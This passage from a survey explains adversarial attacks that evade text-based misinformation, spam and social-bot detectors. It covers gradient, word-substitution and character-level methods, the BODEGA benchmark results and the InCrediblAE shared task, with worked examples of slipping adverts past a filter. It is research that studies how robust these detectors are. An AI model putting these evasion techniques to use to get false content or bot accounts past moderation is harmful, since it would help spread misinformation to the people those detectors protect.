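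A classifier that seems fairly robust when tested with a single step can fail almost completely when the attack takes more steps. Maini and colleagues tested a digit classifier that they had trained to withstand L2 perturbations. It correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered digits, 68.3% after a single L∞ step with ε = 0.3, and 0.4% after many steps within the same budget.

An attack's success also depends on the software used to run it. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result that any of them achieved. One well-known version of PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts. A gradient attack may therefore fail because the detector is robust or because the tester used a poor version of the attack.

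### From embeddings back to words

An attacker can also run PGD on the embeddings that a neural text detector reads, but the perturbed embeddings don't necessarily map to valid words, as *Elephant in the Room* (2020) points out.

Suppose the baking club's filter now reads a two-number embedding for each word, again with weights of 3 and −4. An advert calls a box of cupcakes "a real bargain" and scores 2 above the threshold. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.40 and wants to alter only the word "bargain", which sits at (0, 0). Two other words are nearby, "deal" and "treat":

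| Point | Position | L2 change | Score relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bargain" | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 above |
| best perturbed point | (−0.24, 0.32) | 0.40 | at the threshold |
| "deal" | (−0.10, 0.15) | 0.18 | 1.1 above |
| "treat" | (−0.50, 0.30) | 0.58 | 0.7 below |

The best perturbed point evades the filter within the budget, but it doesn't correspond to any word. The nearest word is "deal", and the filter still flags the advert with that word in it. "Treat" evades the filter but is well over budget. It also loses part of the message, since "a real treat" doesn't convey that the cupcakes are cheap.

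Replacing "bargain" with "deal" moves the input in almost exactly the right direction, but not far enough to evade the filter. In a longer text, an attacker can make up for this by changing more words. If the filter adds up the contributions of all the words, and the advert contains three words that each have a near-synonym like "deal", swapping all three lowers the score by 2.7. The combined L2 change is 0.18 × √3, or about 0.31, so the attack succeeds within the budget, but readers now see three altered words.

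The simplest way to turn perturbed embeddings back into text is to replace each one with the nearest valid word, but the example shows how this can undo the attack. Some methods therefore consider real words during the search. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) uses gradient projection to arrive at real tokens. It also describes an earlier method that steers perturbations towards the embeddings of real words. In the baking example, an attacker using that earlier method would move from "bargain" only towards "deal" or "treat". Attackers can also skip the embeddings and try real words directly.

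### Searching over probabilities

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to use gradients without rounding to the nearest word. For each position in the text, their attack keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary and gives the classifier an average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities can change by tiny amounts, so gradient descent works on them. At the end, the attacker samples real tokens from these probabilities.

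Suppose the baking advertiser gives "treat" a probability of p and "bargain" a probability of 1 − p. The average embedding is (−0.50p, 0.30p), which puts the advert 2 − 2.7p above the threshold, so the search follows the gradient towards a higher p. If it stops at p = 0.9, a draw produces "treat" nine times out of ten. If the draw produces "bargain", the filter flags the advert and the advertiser draws again.

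A blend of several words may evade a neural classifier even when none of the words would do so alone. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the words' weights and then exaggerates the differences between them, so that each blend is close to a single word. They also add two penalties to the objective, one for text to which a language model assigns low probability and one for text whose meaning is far from the original's, as measured by a similarity score.

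Guo and colleagues tested the attack on AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. With full access to a classifier based on the language model BERT, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%. In a second test, the BERT classifier returned only its chosen topic. They optimised the probabilities against their own GPT-2 model, then submitted texts sampled from those probabilities to the BERT classifier. Its accuracy fell to 8.8%, with about 107 queries per story. An attacker who can train a substitute model therefore doesn't need gradients or scores from the real detector.

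These figures count any wrong label as a success, even when the meaning has changed. One story reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. In the altered version, the "eurozone Union" is about to approve accession talks with Barcelona. The classifier changed its label from world news to business. If the original had been a false claim that someone wanted to spread, the attack would have failed because the altered story no longer makes that claim.

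Converting the tokens back to text causes a smaller problem. The attack might produce the tokens "jui" and "cy", which make "juicy", but the classifier then splits that word into "juic" and "y" and gets different embeddings. This affected about 2% of tokens and made little difference to the results. The attack also cannot insert or delete tokens, only replace them.

### TextHoaxer

Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *Text Hoaxer* (2022), searched the embedding space of words using only the classifier's final decisions, with a limit of 1,000 queries per text. Their method, TextHoaxer, works as follows:

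1. Replace random words with synonyms until the classifier gives a wrong answer. This text evades the classifier but usually changes more than it has to.
2. Write the changes as a *perturbation matrix*, with one row per word. Each row is the replacement's embedding minus the original's, so an unchanged word has a row of zeros.
3. Add random noise to the matrix and turn each row back into the nearest allowed synonym. Insert these synonyms into the original text, largest change first, and stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
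4. Use a separate model to measure whether the new text is closer in meaning to the original than the previous version was. If it is, adjust the matrix in the direction of the noise. If it isn't, adjust it the opposite way.
5. Repeat, and keep the most similar text that still fools the classifier.

Two penalties also shrink the values in the matrix. One discourages replacements that are far from the original word, and the other pushes small rows to zero, which restores the original words.

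TextHoaxer estimates the slope of the similarity score, which the attacker can compute without querying the detector, rather than the slope of the detector's score, which PGD uses. It uses the detector's yes-or-no answers only to check whether a candidate still meets the non-detection constraint. This is close to the minimum-norm form of the problem, with loss of similarity in place of the norm.

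In a 2022 comparison by Ye and colleagues, TextHoaxer did better on automatic measures than five older methods. When it attacked a BERT classifier of short movie reviews, the altered texts had an average similarity of 67.3% to the originals, against 62.5% for the next best method, a genetic algorithm called HLBB. It also changed fewer words, 11.9% against HLBB's 14.5%.

TextHoaxer and the other five methods evaded the classifier equally often because they all started from the same random replacements. People also saw little improvement with TextHoaxer. When volunteers ranked the six methods' texts by similarity to the original, TextHoaxer and HLBB tied with an average rank of 3.39, and the worst method averaged 3.67.

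The synonyms can change a text's meaning. In one published example, TextHoaxer changed "intense" to "ponderous" in a review that praised "an intense and effective film", and the classifier then rated the review as negative instead of positive. Since "ponderous" is a criticism, the negative rating may have been correct.

### Changing the vector or changing the thing itself

Attackers face the same difficulty with other kinds of data. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *feature-space attacks*, which change the vector of numbers, from *problem-space attacks*, which change the real object, such as a post, a program or an account. A detector can always turn an object into a vector, but an attacker usually can't turn an arbitrary vector back into an object.

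An attacker who finds a good perturbation δ must therefore look for a real change to the object that has roughly that effect. The object's new vector is then x + δ + η, where η is the *side-effect features*, the extra changes to the vector that come with changing the real object. In the baking example, δ is (−0.24, 0.32). Choosing "deal" adds a side effect of (0.14, −0.17), which raises the score by 1.1 and makes the attack fail. Choosing "treat" adds (−0.26, −0.02), which lowers the score by another 0.7. With something as complicated as a program, the attacker generally can't work out the side effects in advance.

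Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on a problem-space attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still serve its purpose, which for a false post means conveying the same message. The result must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive any automatic clean-up before detection, such as image compression.

They also prove that if no vector that satisfies the constraints on real objects evades the detector, no real object does either. The reverse doesn't always hold, because an evading vector may not belong to any object that the attacker can make. It does hold if the attacker can set every feature to any allowed value, as with the pixels of a picture. So a successful feature-space attack on a picture is usually a real threat, while one on a text or an account may only indicate a possible threat.

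### Features of accounts and of a post's spread

Some detectors use features of the account and of how a post spreads, which may include the account's follower count, its age in days, its posts per hour, or the number of people who share the post. PGD can easily find a small change to a vector of these features, but many such changes are impossible in practice. An attacker can't make an account older overnight, and the number of shares depends on other people. Some features also constrain each other. A post shared by 40 different people has at least 40 shares, so no real post could have 40 sharers and 30 shares.

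Suppose the baking club has a filter for spam accounts that reads an account's age in days, total posts and average posts per day. One account is 50 days old and has 100 posts, so its vector is (50, 100, 2). It scores 0.8 above the threshold. The filter adds 1 to the score for each post per day, and subtracts 0.01 for each day of age and 0.02 for each total post.

Halving the average rate would lower the score by 1 and get the account through. But (50, 100, 1) is impossible, because 100 posts in 50 days is two a day. The spammer can get the rate down to 1 in two ways:

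| Real change | New vector | Side effect | Change in score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post nothing for 50 days | (100, 100, 1) | 50 days older | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | not flagged |
| Delete 50 posts | (50, 50, 1) | 50 fewer posts | −1 + 1 = 0 | flagged |

Waiting works even better than the impossible change would have, but the spammer loses 50 days of advertising. Deleting posts is quick but doesn't help, because the filter is more likely to flag accounts with few posts.

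An L_p budget is a poor measure of effort here. It adds days to posts as if they were the same unit and ignores how hard each is to change. Pierazzi and colleagues find that a limit on the size of the feature change matters less in problem-space attacks. It is better to weight each account feature by how hard it is to change, as Lowd and Meek did for spam.

Recent work on social bots, which are accounts run by software, largely agrees about which features are hard for an attacker to change. *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems* (2026) describes account metadata as hard to fake and network connections as hard to build, while text is easy to rewrite. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) differs slightly on metadata. It assumes that an attacker can fill in a new account's profile fields however they like. The attacker can't edit the platform's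 record of when the account was created, what it has posted and followed, or how many lists other users have added it to.

*BotSSCL* (2024) measured how often changes to account and post features get a bot past a detector. Starting from 200 samples, it searched combinations of feature values by brute force. Changing the numbers of followers and followed accounts produced one evasion (0.5%) after about 10 hours. Changing tweet metadata produced five (2.5%) after about 9 hours.

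These rates are low, but they come from one detector, and the attacker could change only two or three features at a time. With one success against five, it is also hard to tell which group of features is weaker. The search only altered feature values, so someone running a real bot would still have to obtain the followers. Having to make such changes in practice can lower success rates. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies of malicious apps overestimated their success rates because they didn't properly check that the altered apps still worked as intended.

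A detector that relies on features an attacker can't easily change should be harder to evade by rewriting posts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reports that behavioural features alone were enough to detect bots on a current benchmark, and that they stayed effective when a language model realistically rewrote the bots' text. But account age won't expose sleeper accounts, which operators create months or years early to build up an ordinary-looking history. The method also judges accounts rather than claims, so it offers little help when a real person with an old account posts something false.

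## How does a budget work when the input is text?

The smallest possible change to a text is one character, so an attacker can't alter the text with faint noise. L_p norms don't apply directly to text, so a budget instead limits the number of edits, the change in meaning, or both.

### Counting edits

The closest equivalent of the L0 norm is the *Hamming distance*, which counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. It can't handle insertions or deletions, so attacks that use them need the edit distance. Either distance can count words or characters. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists these two as the usual distance limits in the attacks it surveys.

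Edit counts say little about whether the message survives:

| Original | Altered | Word edits | Character edits | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cakes are fresh" | "The cakes are not fresh" | 1 | 4 | reversed |
| "an American 1986 film" | "an American 1987 film" | 1 | 1 | changed from true to false |
| "contrived situations … totally estranged" | "engineered circumstances … fully estranged" | 3 | about 20 | kept |

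The example with the changed year comes from the BODEGA tests by Przybyła and colleagues, in which BERT-ATTACK altered a claim about the film *Hannah and Her Sisters*. The edit changed the detector's verdict but also made the claim false, so if the detector had classified the original correctly, its new verdict was correct too. The third example is a line from a film review, quoted in VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL's TextFooler generates adversarial text to fool AI natural language models*.

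With a budget of one word, an attacker can add the negation or change the year, either of which destroys the message, but can't make the three synonym swaps that preserve it. A budget of three words permits the synonym swaps but still permits the negation and the wrong year.

BODEGA turns the character edit distance into a similarity score by dividing it by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1. The claim about the film is 48 characters long, so changing the year gives it a score of 1 − 1/48, or about 0.98, which is almost perfect.

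### Limiting the change in meaning

Many attacks therefore also require a minimum similarity in meaning between the original and altered texts. A separate model converts both texts into embeddings and computes their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. For the toy embeddings of "starts" and "begins", (0.8, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.2), it is 0.99. The attacker discards any altered text whose similarity is below a chosen limit, such as 0.9.

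The weakness of this check is the model used to measure similarity. Roth and colleagues write that automatic measures are not yet close to human judgement. BODEGA measures similarity with BLEURT, partly because BLEURT's training included contradictory sentences, which should help it detect a negation.

Attackers also restrict which words they change. Common rules forbid changing a word twice, replacing function words such as "the", or replacing a word with one that is a different part of speech. Some attacks on review classifiers don't change negations. None of these rules would necessarily stop someone from replacing 1986 with 1987, since both are numbers and the sentence stays grammatical.

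### The search

Even with these limits, an attacker can't try every altered version of a text. If the text has W words and each has T possible replacements, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions. For 20 words with 10 replacements each, that is about 670 billion billion.

Most attacks narrow this down by finding out which words matter most. A typical search goes like this:

1. Delete or mask each word in turn and query the detector. The words whose removal lowers the score most are the most important.
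2. Take the most important word, collect possible replacements and discard those that break the rules on meaning or grammar.
3. Query the detector with each remaining replacement and keep the one that gives the lowest score.
4. Stop if the detector no longer flags the text. Otherwise, move on to the next word until the budget runs out.

Suppose the baking club's filter gives "Cheap fresh cupcakes today" a score of 0.90, with a threshold of 0.50. Deleting "cheap" lowers the score by 0.35, "today" by 0.20, "fresh" by 0.10 and "cupcakes" by 0.05. The advertiser tries three synonyms for "cheap", and the best, "affordable", lowers the score to 0.62. The advertiser then tries two replacements for "today", and "now" lowers the score to 0.48, so the advert passes the filter. The search takes nine queries after the one that scored the original advert. If the budget allowed only one word to be changed,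 the search would have failed with a score of 0.62.

The ranking only works if the filter returns scores.

### How many queries each search needs

Ranking the words once is quick, but it can miss combinations that work well together. *Greedy search* tries every replacement for every word, keeps the single best change and then starts again with the altered text. *Beam search* does the same but keeps several of the best texts at each step instead of one.

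*Genetic search* keeps a population of altered texts, changes a word in each and combines the more successful ones into new texts. *Particle swarm search* also keeps a group of texts, but moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best version found across the group.

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods in attacks on BERT classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative, keeping the allowed replacements the same. The table gives the results with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The second column is a rough worst case calculated from the paper's formulas for a 100-word text with 10 replacements per word, a beam width of 8, and populations of 60 that run for 20 rounds.

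| Search | Worst-case queries | Yelp reviews: success, average queries | Short film reviews: success, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked words (by deletion) | 1,100 | 54.3%, 238 | 54.0%, 40 |
| Greedy | 50,000 | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 |
| Beam | 400,000 | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 |
| Genetic | 12,000 | 62.1%, 8,257 | 65.6%, 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | 1.2 million | 74.9%, 28,971 | 65.4%, 2,078 |

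The averages cover only successful attacks. On the longer Yelp reviews, swarm search had a success rate about 21 percentage points higher than ranked words but needed over 120 times as many queries. On short film reviews, swarm search did no better than beam search. Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries for ranked words and quadruples it for greedy and beam search. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend ranked words for long texts and beam search for texts of one or two sentences.

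Genetic and swarm search do especially badly when queries are scarce. *TextHacker* (2022) explains that a population of 4 explores too few options, while a population of 30 uses too many queries in each round. The number of queries also depends on the set-up. In BODEGA, swarm search averaged about 100 queries per propaganda sentence, compared with 887 for genetic search.

The choice of allowed replacements can matter more than the search method. On Yelp reviews, the ranked-word search succeeded 33.7% of the time with neighbours from an embedding space, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with another lexical database, HowNet, though the similarity checks also differed somewhat. A new attack with a higher success rate may therefore just have looser rules about what counts as a valid change.

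### Changing characters

*HotFlip*, by Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), is a white-box attack that uses gradients to choose which characters to change. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the alphabet, so the gradient gives a slope for every possible character at every position. HotFlip estimates the effect of replacing a character by subtracting the old character's slope from the new one's. If the slope of a detector's score is 0.2 for the current "e" and −0.5 for "a", changing "e" to "a" should lower the score by about 0.7.

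HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible flip from one gradient computation. For a 100-character text and a 70-character alphabet, a search with a beam of 10 and a budget of 5 flips needs about 50 gradient computations. Testing every flip directly in the same search would take about 350,000 queries.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level classifier that sorts news stories by topic. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "world" to "science and technology". They allowed changes to 10% of the characters, but successful attacks needed only 4.18% on average. The changes misled people much less than the classifier. Human readers' median accuracy at naming the topic fell from 87.49% on the original stories to 85.71% on the altered ones.

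*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which changes characters without needing gradients. DeepWordBug ranks words by their effect on the classifier's score, then misspells the most important ones by swapping two letters or by replacing, deleting or inserting one. "Artist" might become "Artsit" or "Artst". Many word-based classifiers have a fixed dictionary and treat anything outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a typo can hide an important word from the classifier while people can still read it.

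Most of these typos count as one character edit. Swapping two neighbouring letters counts as two, because Levenshtein distance doesn't treat a swap as a single operation.

### Changing words

Word-level attacks look more natural than typos, but they put the message at greater risk. They differ mainly in where they get their replacements.

PWWS takes synonyms from WordNet. It ranks each word by combining the effect of masking it with the improvement from its best synonym, so it has to test all the synonyms before it makes a change. In the Yelp test, PWWS's ranking raised the success rate from 54.3% to 58.2%, but it also raised the average number of queries from 238 to 395.

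A synonym from a thesaurus may not fit the sense the author meant. For example, "wealthy" is a synonym for "rich", but it would be wrong in an advert for a rich chocolate cake. Checking parts of speech wouldn't catch this error, because both words are adjectives.

TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), looks for replacement words with nearby embeddings. Ordinary embeddings place words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as many opposites do. "Fast" and "slow" can both describe a car, for example, so a search for neighbours of one may find the other. TextFooler therefore uses *counter-fitted* embeddings, adjusted to bring synonyms together and push opposites apart. It also checks that the replacement has the same part of speech as the original word and that the whole text stays similar to the original.

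BERT-ATTACK and BAE get their suggestions from the language model BERT, which predicts words that fit the surrounding text. This avoids some of the thesaurus's mistakes, such as changing "rich chocolate cake" to "wealthy chocolate cake". But a word that fits can still change the meaning, as when "burnt" replaces "delicious" in "The cake was delicious". BERT-ATTACK only replaces words, while BAE can also insert new ones, so the Hamming distance doesn't work as a budget for BAE.

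### Learning from earlier attempts

All these attacks start over with each text, but a persistent attacker could remember what worked. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) introduces XARELLO, which imitates such an attacker using reinforcement learning (training a program through rewards).

During an adaptation phase, XARELLO tries replacements on practice texts. It receives a reward of 1 when it changes the detector's decision, and otherwise a reward equal to how far the score moved toward a different decision. A neural network learns to predict the reward from each possible replacement, including rewards from the later changes it makes possible. In the attack phase, XARELLO stops learning and makes the replacements with the highest predicted rewards. It begins with ten attempts of up to five changes each and allows more changes if these fail.

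On a BERT fact-checking detector, XARELLO needed an average of 7.4 queries per text, compared with 54.3 for DeepWordBug and 146.7 for BERT-ATTACK. Without the adaptation phase, in which it trains on the same detector, XARELLO needed 74.1 queries, so this phase accounted for about half of its advantage over BERT-ATTACK.

These figures leave out the queries XARELLO makes while practising. For the fact-checking task, it went through 3,200 texts 20 times, trying up to 25 changes to each text every time, or up to 1.6 million trial changes before the attack begins. The approach suits someone who has many posts to get past one detector, or who can practise where queries aren't counted. An update to the detector could make some of what XARELLO has learned useless.

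XARELLO works less well on long news articles, where it has up to 10,240 replacements to choose from at each step. It also often replaces parts of words, which can produce non-words such as "hypoclipically" for "hypocritically". Readers may miss some of these changes, but others make the sentence ungrammatical.

### When one word is enough

An attacker may not need a budget of several words. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) counted how many successful attacks on BERT classifiers had changed only one word. One of the attacks, CLARE, gets its suggested word changes from a language model.

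| Attack | One-word share, news topics | One-word share, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

The journal *Expert Systems* published the study in July 2025. In Chandler (2025), *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, the study's senior author, Kalyan Veeramachaneni, says that "most of the time" the change was a single word. That is true of BAE and CLARE on film reviews, but on news stories all three attacks made single-word changes less than 40% of the time.

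The same words often changed the labels of many texts. Inserting "online" into business stories, for example, repeatedly made the classifier label them as technology news. Xu and colleagues measure this effect with κ, the share of correctly classified texts whose label can be changed by replacing one word with a given word. They define the classifier's robustness, ρ, as 1 minus the average κ over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of four words with κ values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the average is 0.2 and ρ is 0.8.

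Although ρ was 90.9% for the news classifier, 95% of the words in its vocabulary could each change the label of at least 6.5% of the stories, and the most powerful 0.1% could change as many as 38.7%. For film reviews, the corresponding figures were 12.4% and 49.4%. These figures include replacements that turn a sentence into nonsense, because they were calculated without regard to meaning or grammar.

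Xu and colleagues then built SP-Attack, which changes one word per text, tries only the 50 words with the highest κ and requires a cosine similarity above 0.8. It succeeded on 82.7% of the news stories and 93.5% of the film reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Human annotators judged that the original label still applied to 87% of the altered news stories and 93% of the altered reviews.

On a hate-speech dataset, SP-Attack succeeded 92.1% of the time. Those successes include harmless posts that the classifier switched to labelling as hateful, which wouldn't help an evader. Finding the most powerful words requires the classifier's gradients, although an insider could find the words and leak the list.

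An L0 budget of one word is therefore much less restrictive than it sounds. The news stories have 43 words on average and the classifier's vocabulary has about 30,000, so replacing a single word can produce about 1.3 million different texts. If the attacker can use only 10 synonyms for each word, the number falls to 430.

Stricter rules on replacements can make successful one-word attacks much rarer. In a word-level version of HotFlip, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one and to have a similar embedding. With one or two changes, they could fool an older film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. The rules probably explain much of the difference from SP-Attack's results, although the classifiers and datasets also differ. SP-Attack checks the similarity of the whole text, which can stay high even when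 one word changes completely.

The smallest L0 budget that allows any change is one word, so a tester who wants a tighter limit has to restrict which replacements are allowed. A success rate for "one-word attacks" means little unless the tester also states those restrictions.

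## How often are misinformation detectors evaded, and does the message survive?

Most of the success rates so far come from classifiers that sort film reviews or news topics. For misinformation, the most systematic evidence comes from BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues. Nearly all earlier studies of misinformation detectors used different data, detectors and attacks, so their results were hard to compare. BODEGA runs the same attacks on the same texts and measures how often each attack changes the detector's decision, how similar the altered text is to the original and how many queries the attack needs.

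### Four tasks, eight attacks, four detectors

BODEGA covers four tasks, with about 400 texts to attack in each:

| Task | Text | What counts as non-credible | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | a news article | journalists rated the outlet as hyperpartisan | 400 |
| Propaganda | a sentence from a news article | it uses one of 14 propaganda techniques | 416 |
| Fact-checking | a claim and evidence from Wikipedia | the evidence refutes the claim | 405 |
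| Rumours | a Twitter post and its replies | the post has no reliable source | 415 |

Only the fact-checking task is about whether a claim is false. A hyperpartisan article can be accurate, and some rumours turn out to be true. The news articles are also labelled according to their outlet, not individually, so a detector trained on them mostly learns the writing style of partisan outlets. An attacker can change an article's style without changing its content. In fact-checking, the detector compares the content of the claim with the evidence, so an attacker can change less without altering the message.

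The last section described seven of the eight attacks: BERT-ATTACK, BAE, TextFooler, PWWS, DeepWordBug, and the genetic and particle swarm searches. The eighth, SCPN, paraphrases the whole text. The four detectors are a BiLSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, Google's open language model.

Some of these detectors make many mistakes even when nobody attacks them. Przybyła and colleagues report the detectors' F-scores, which combine missed texts and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. The larger Gemma scores 0.97 on fact-checking but only 0.68 on propaganda, and the BiLSTM scores 0.49 on propaganda. Propaganda may therefore get past such a detector unaltered.

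### One score for evasion and similarity

BODEGA gives each altered text a score between 0 and 1:

score = evasion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Evasion is 1 if the detector's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score, and character similarity is the edit-distance score from the last section.

When BERT-ATTACK replaced "Despite" with "Given" in the propaganda sentence, the detector's decision changed, so evasion is 1. The replacement takes six character edits and the original sentence has 131 characters, so character similarity is 1 − 6/131, or about 0.95. If the BLEURT score for similarity in meaning were 0.80 (an invented figure), the overall score would be 1 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. If the detector had still flagged the sentence, the overall score would be 0, however similar the two versions were.

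An attack's overall score is its average over all the texts, with failures counted as 0. If BERT-ATTACK scored 0.76 on this sentence and failed on a second one, its average would be 0.38.

Because the score requires evasion first and then measures similarity, it resembles the minimum-norm form of the attack problem.

The drawback is that very different attacks can get the same score. An attack that always evades the detector with a similarity of 0.5 scores 0.5, and so does one that evades it half the time with almost no visible change. It therefore helps to look at the parts of the score separately too. SCPN, for example, changed the detector's decision on 82% of the news articles but scored 0.00, because its paraphrases kept hardly any of the original text (their average character similarity to the originals was 0.02).

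### How often the attacks succeed

BERT-ATTACK scored highest on three of the four tasks, and the genetic search narrowly beat it on propaganda. The table gives BERT-ATTACK's results, averaged over the four detectors. The column for non-credible texts averages the results that Przybyła and colleagues published for each detector, and the other columns cover all texts.

| Task | Decision changed, all texts | Evasion, non-credible texts only | Semantic similarity | Queries per text |
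|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 90% | 85% | 0.63 | 910 |
| Fact-checking | 83% | 76% | 0.72 | 153 |
| Propaganda | 72% | 84% | 0.69 | 76 |
| Rumours | 62% | 89% | 0.42 | 860 |

The rates for all texts include credible texts that the detector starts to flag after the attack. The targeted test leaves these out.

This makes a big difference for rumours, which go from the hardest task for the attacker to the easiest, probably because only a third of the rumour threads and 29% of the propaganda sentences are non-credible. A detector trained mostly on credible texts tends to favour the credible label, so an attacker needs less effort to get a non-credible text passed. In the other two tasks, about half the texts are non-credible, and targeted attacks succeed slightly less often.

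The low semantic similarity for rumours suggests that many of those attacks damaged the message, but Przybyła and colleagues advise caution because tweets are full of links, hashtags and fragments that BLEURT may not handle well.

DeepWordBug's misspellings had the highest semantic similarity to the original texts on every task, between 0.70 and 0.83, but they changed the detector's decision on only 19% to 33% of texts. The genetic search succeeded on 84% of propaganda sentences, more than BERT-ATTACK did, but needed over ten times as many queries.

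### Are larger detectors safer?

Larger models generally classify unaltered texts better, so one might expect them to be harder to fool. The table shows the highest score that any of the eight attacks achieved against each detector in the targeted test, so a lower number means a more robust detector:

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma, 2 billion | Gemma, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan news | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
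| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The BiLSTM, by far the smallest model, is the easiest to attack on every task. Among the other models, larger ones aren't reliably harder to attack. On fact-checking, the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT, with evasion rates of 80% and 62%. On hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was harder to evade than BERT, with the best attack's evasion rate at 55% compared with 95%.

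The fact-checking result also depends heavily on BERT-ATTACK. Five of the eight attacks scored lower against the larger Gemma than against BERT. DeepWordBug got 27% of the false claims past BERT but only 3% past Gemma. An attacker can pick whichever attack works best, so the highest score is the right one for judging security. But the results don't show that large models are more fragile in general.

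The detectors differed in training as well as size. To save computing power, Przybyła and colleagues trained the Gemma detectors by adjusting a small set of added parameters at reduced numerical precision, which could explain some of the gap. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, reran the benchmark with a new attack and again found that the Gemma detectors were not consistently more robust than BERT.

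### Reading the best examples

To check the similarity scores, Przybyła and colleagues read 80 of the texts that BERT-ATTACK had altered to fool the BiLSTM, the 20 with the highest scores in each task. They judged that 82.5% kept the original meaning well enough for the attack to count as a success.

The share varied a lot by task:

| Task | Meaning kept | Most common kind of change |
|---|---|---|
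| Propaganda | 20 of 20 | a synonym, such as "houses" for "homes" |
| Hyperpartisan news | 19 of 20 | a change to a few unimportant sentences |
| Fact-checking | 15 of 20 | a change of punctuation or a typo |
| Rumours | 12 of 20 | a large change in meaning |

News articles repeat their main points, so one wrong word rarely changes the message. In an article about the Syrian army retaking Aleppo, BERT-ATTACK changed "east Aleppo" to "south Aleppo" in one sentence. Przybyła and colleagues counted this as a success because the rest of the article still carried the message. In a rumour thread, replies often go off topic, so a changed word in the first post may alter the meaning of the whole thread.

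The 82.5% is probably close to the best case because it comes from the highest-scoring examples of a strong attack on the weakest detector. A random sample of successful attacks would presumably give a worse result.

In fact-checking, some of the harmless-looking edits were in the evidence rather than the claim, because BODEGA lets the attacker alter both. In one example, BERT-ATTACK only replaced a comma with a question mark in the Wikipedia text about a film director. Someone who posts a false claim can't normally edit the evidence that a detector compares it with. Przybyła and colleagues argue that it is still reasonable to assume the attacker can, because anyone can edit Wikipedia, but the edit would have to survive there until the detector reads it.

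### The InCrediblAE shared task

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up and results of InCrediblAE, a 2024 competition that used BODEGA. Six teams tried to alter texts from the four BODEGA tasks and from a fifth task, which was to determine whether a tweet supported a known false claim about COVID-19.

Each team attacked three detectors: a BiLSTM, BERT and a version of RoBERTa that the organisers had hardened with adversarial training. The teams learned about the RoBERTa detector only a week before the deadline. The teams' methods and two older attacks, included for comparison, produced 53,544 altered texts, one for each combination of the 2,231 originals, three detectors and eight methods.

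The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over the 15 combinations of task and detector:

| Team or older attack | What it mainly changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | words | 0.7458 |
| TextTrojaners | words | 0.7074 |
| TurQUaz | characters and spaces | 0.4859 |
| Palöri | words | 0.4776 |
| BERT-ATTACK (older attack) | words | 0.4261 |
| MMU_NLP | characters and words | 0.3848 |
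| SINAI | characters | 0.3507 |
| DeepWordBug (older attack) | characters | 0.2682 |

OpenFact and TextTrojaners were far ahead of the rest. Both replaced words and searched widely for replacements that worked. SINAI came last among the teams. It replaced letters with similar-looking characters, such as "l" with "1".

The organisers then had people check a random sample of 100 successful attacks by each team on the RoBERTa fact-checking detector. They chose fact-checking because even a small edit can change a claim's meaning, which makes automatic scoring especially difficult. For each text, one participant and one organiser judged whether the altered version kept the original meaning, changed it or made no sense. A third person settled disagreements.

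Ranking the teams by how often their texts kept the original meaning nearly reversed the leaderboard. SINAI's texts kept it 99% of the time and OpenFact's only 11%. TextTrojaners, second on the leaderboard, came last with 7%.

### How many attacks succeed in both respects?

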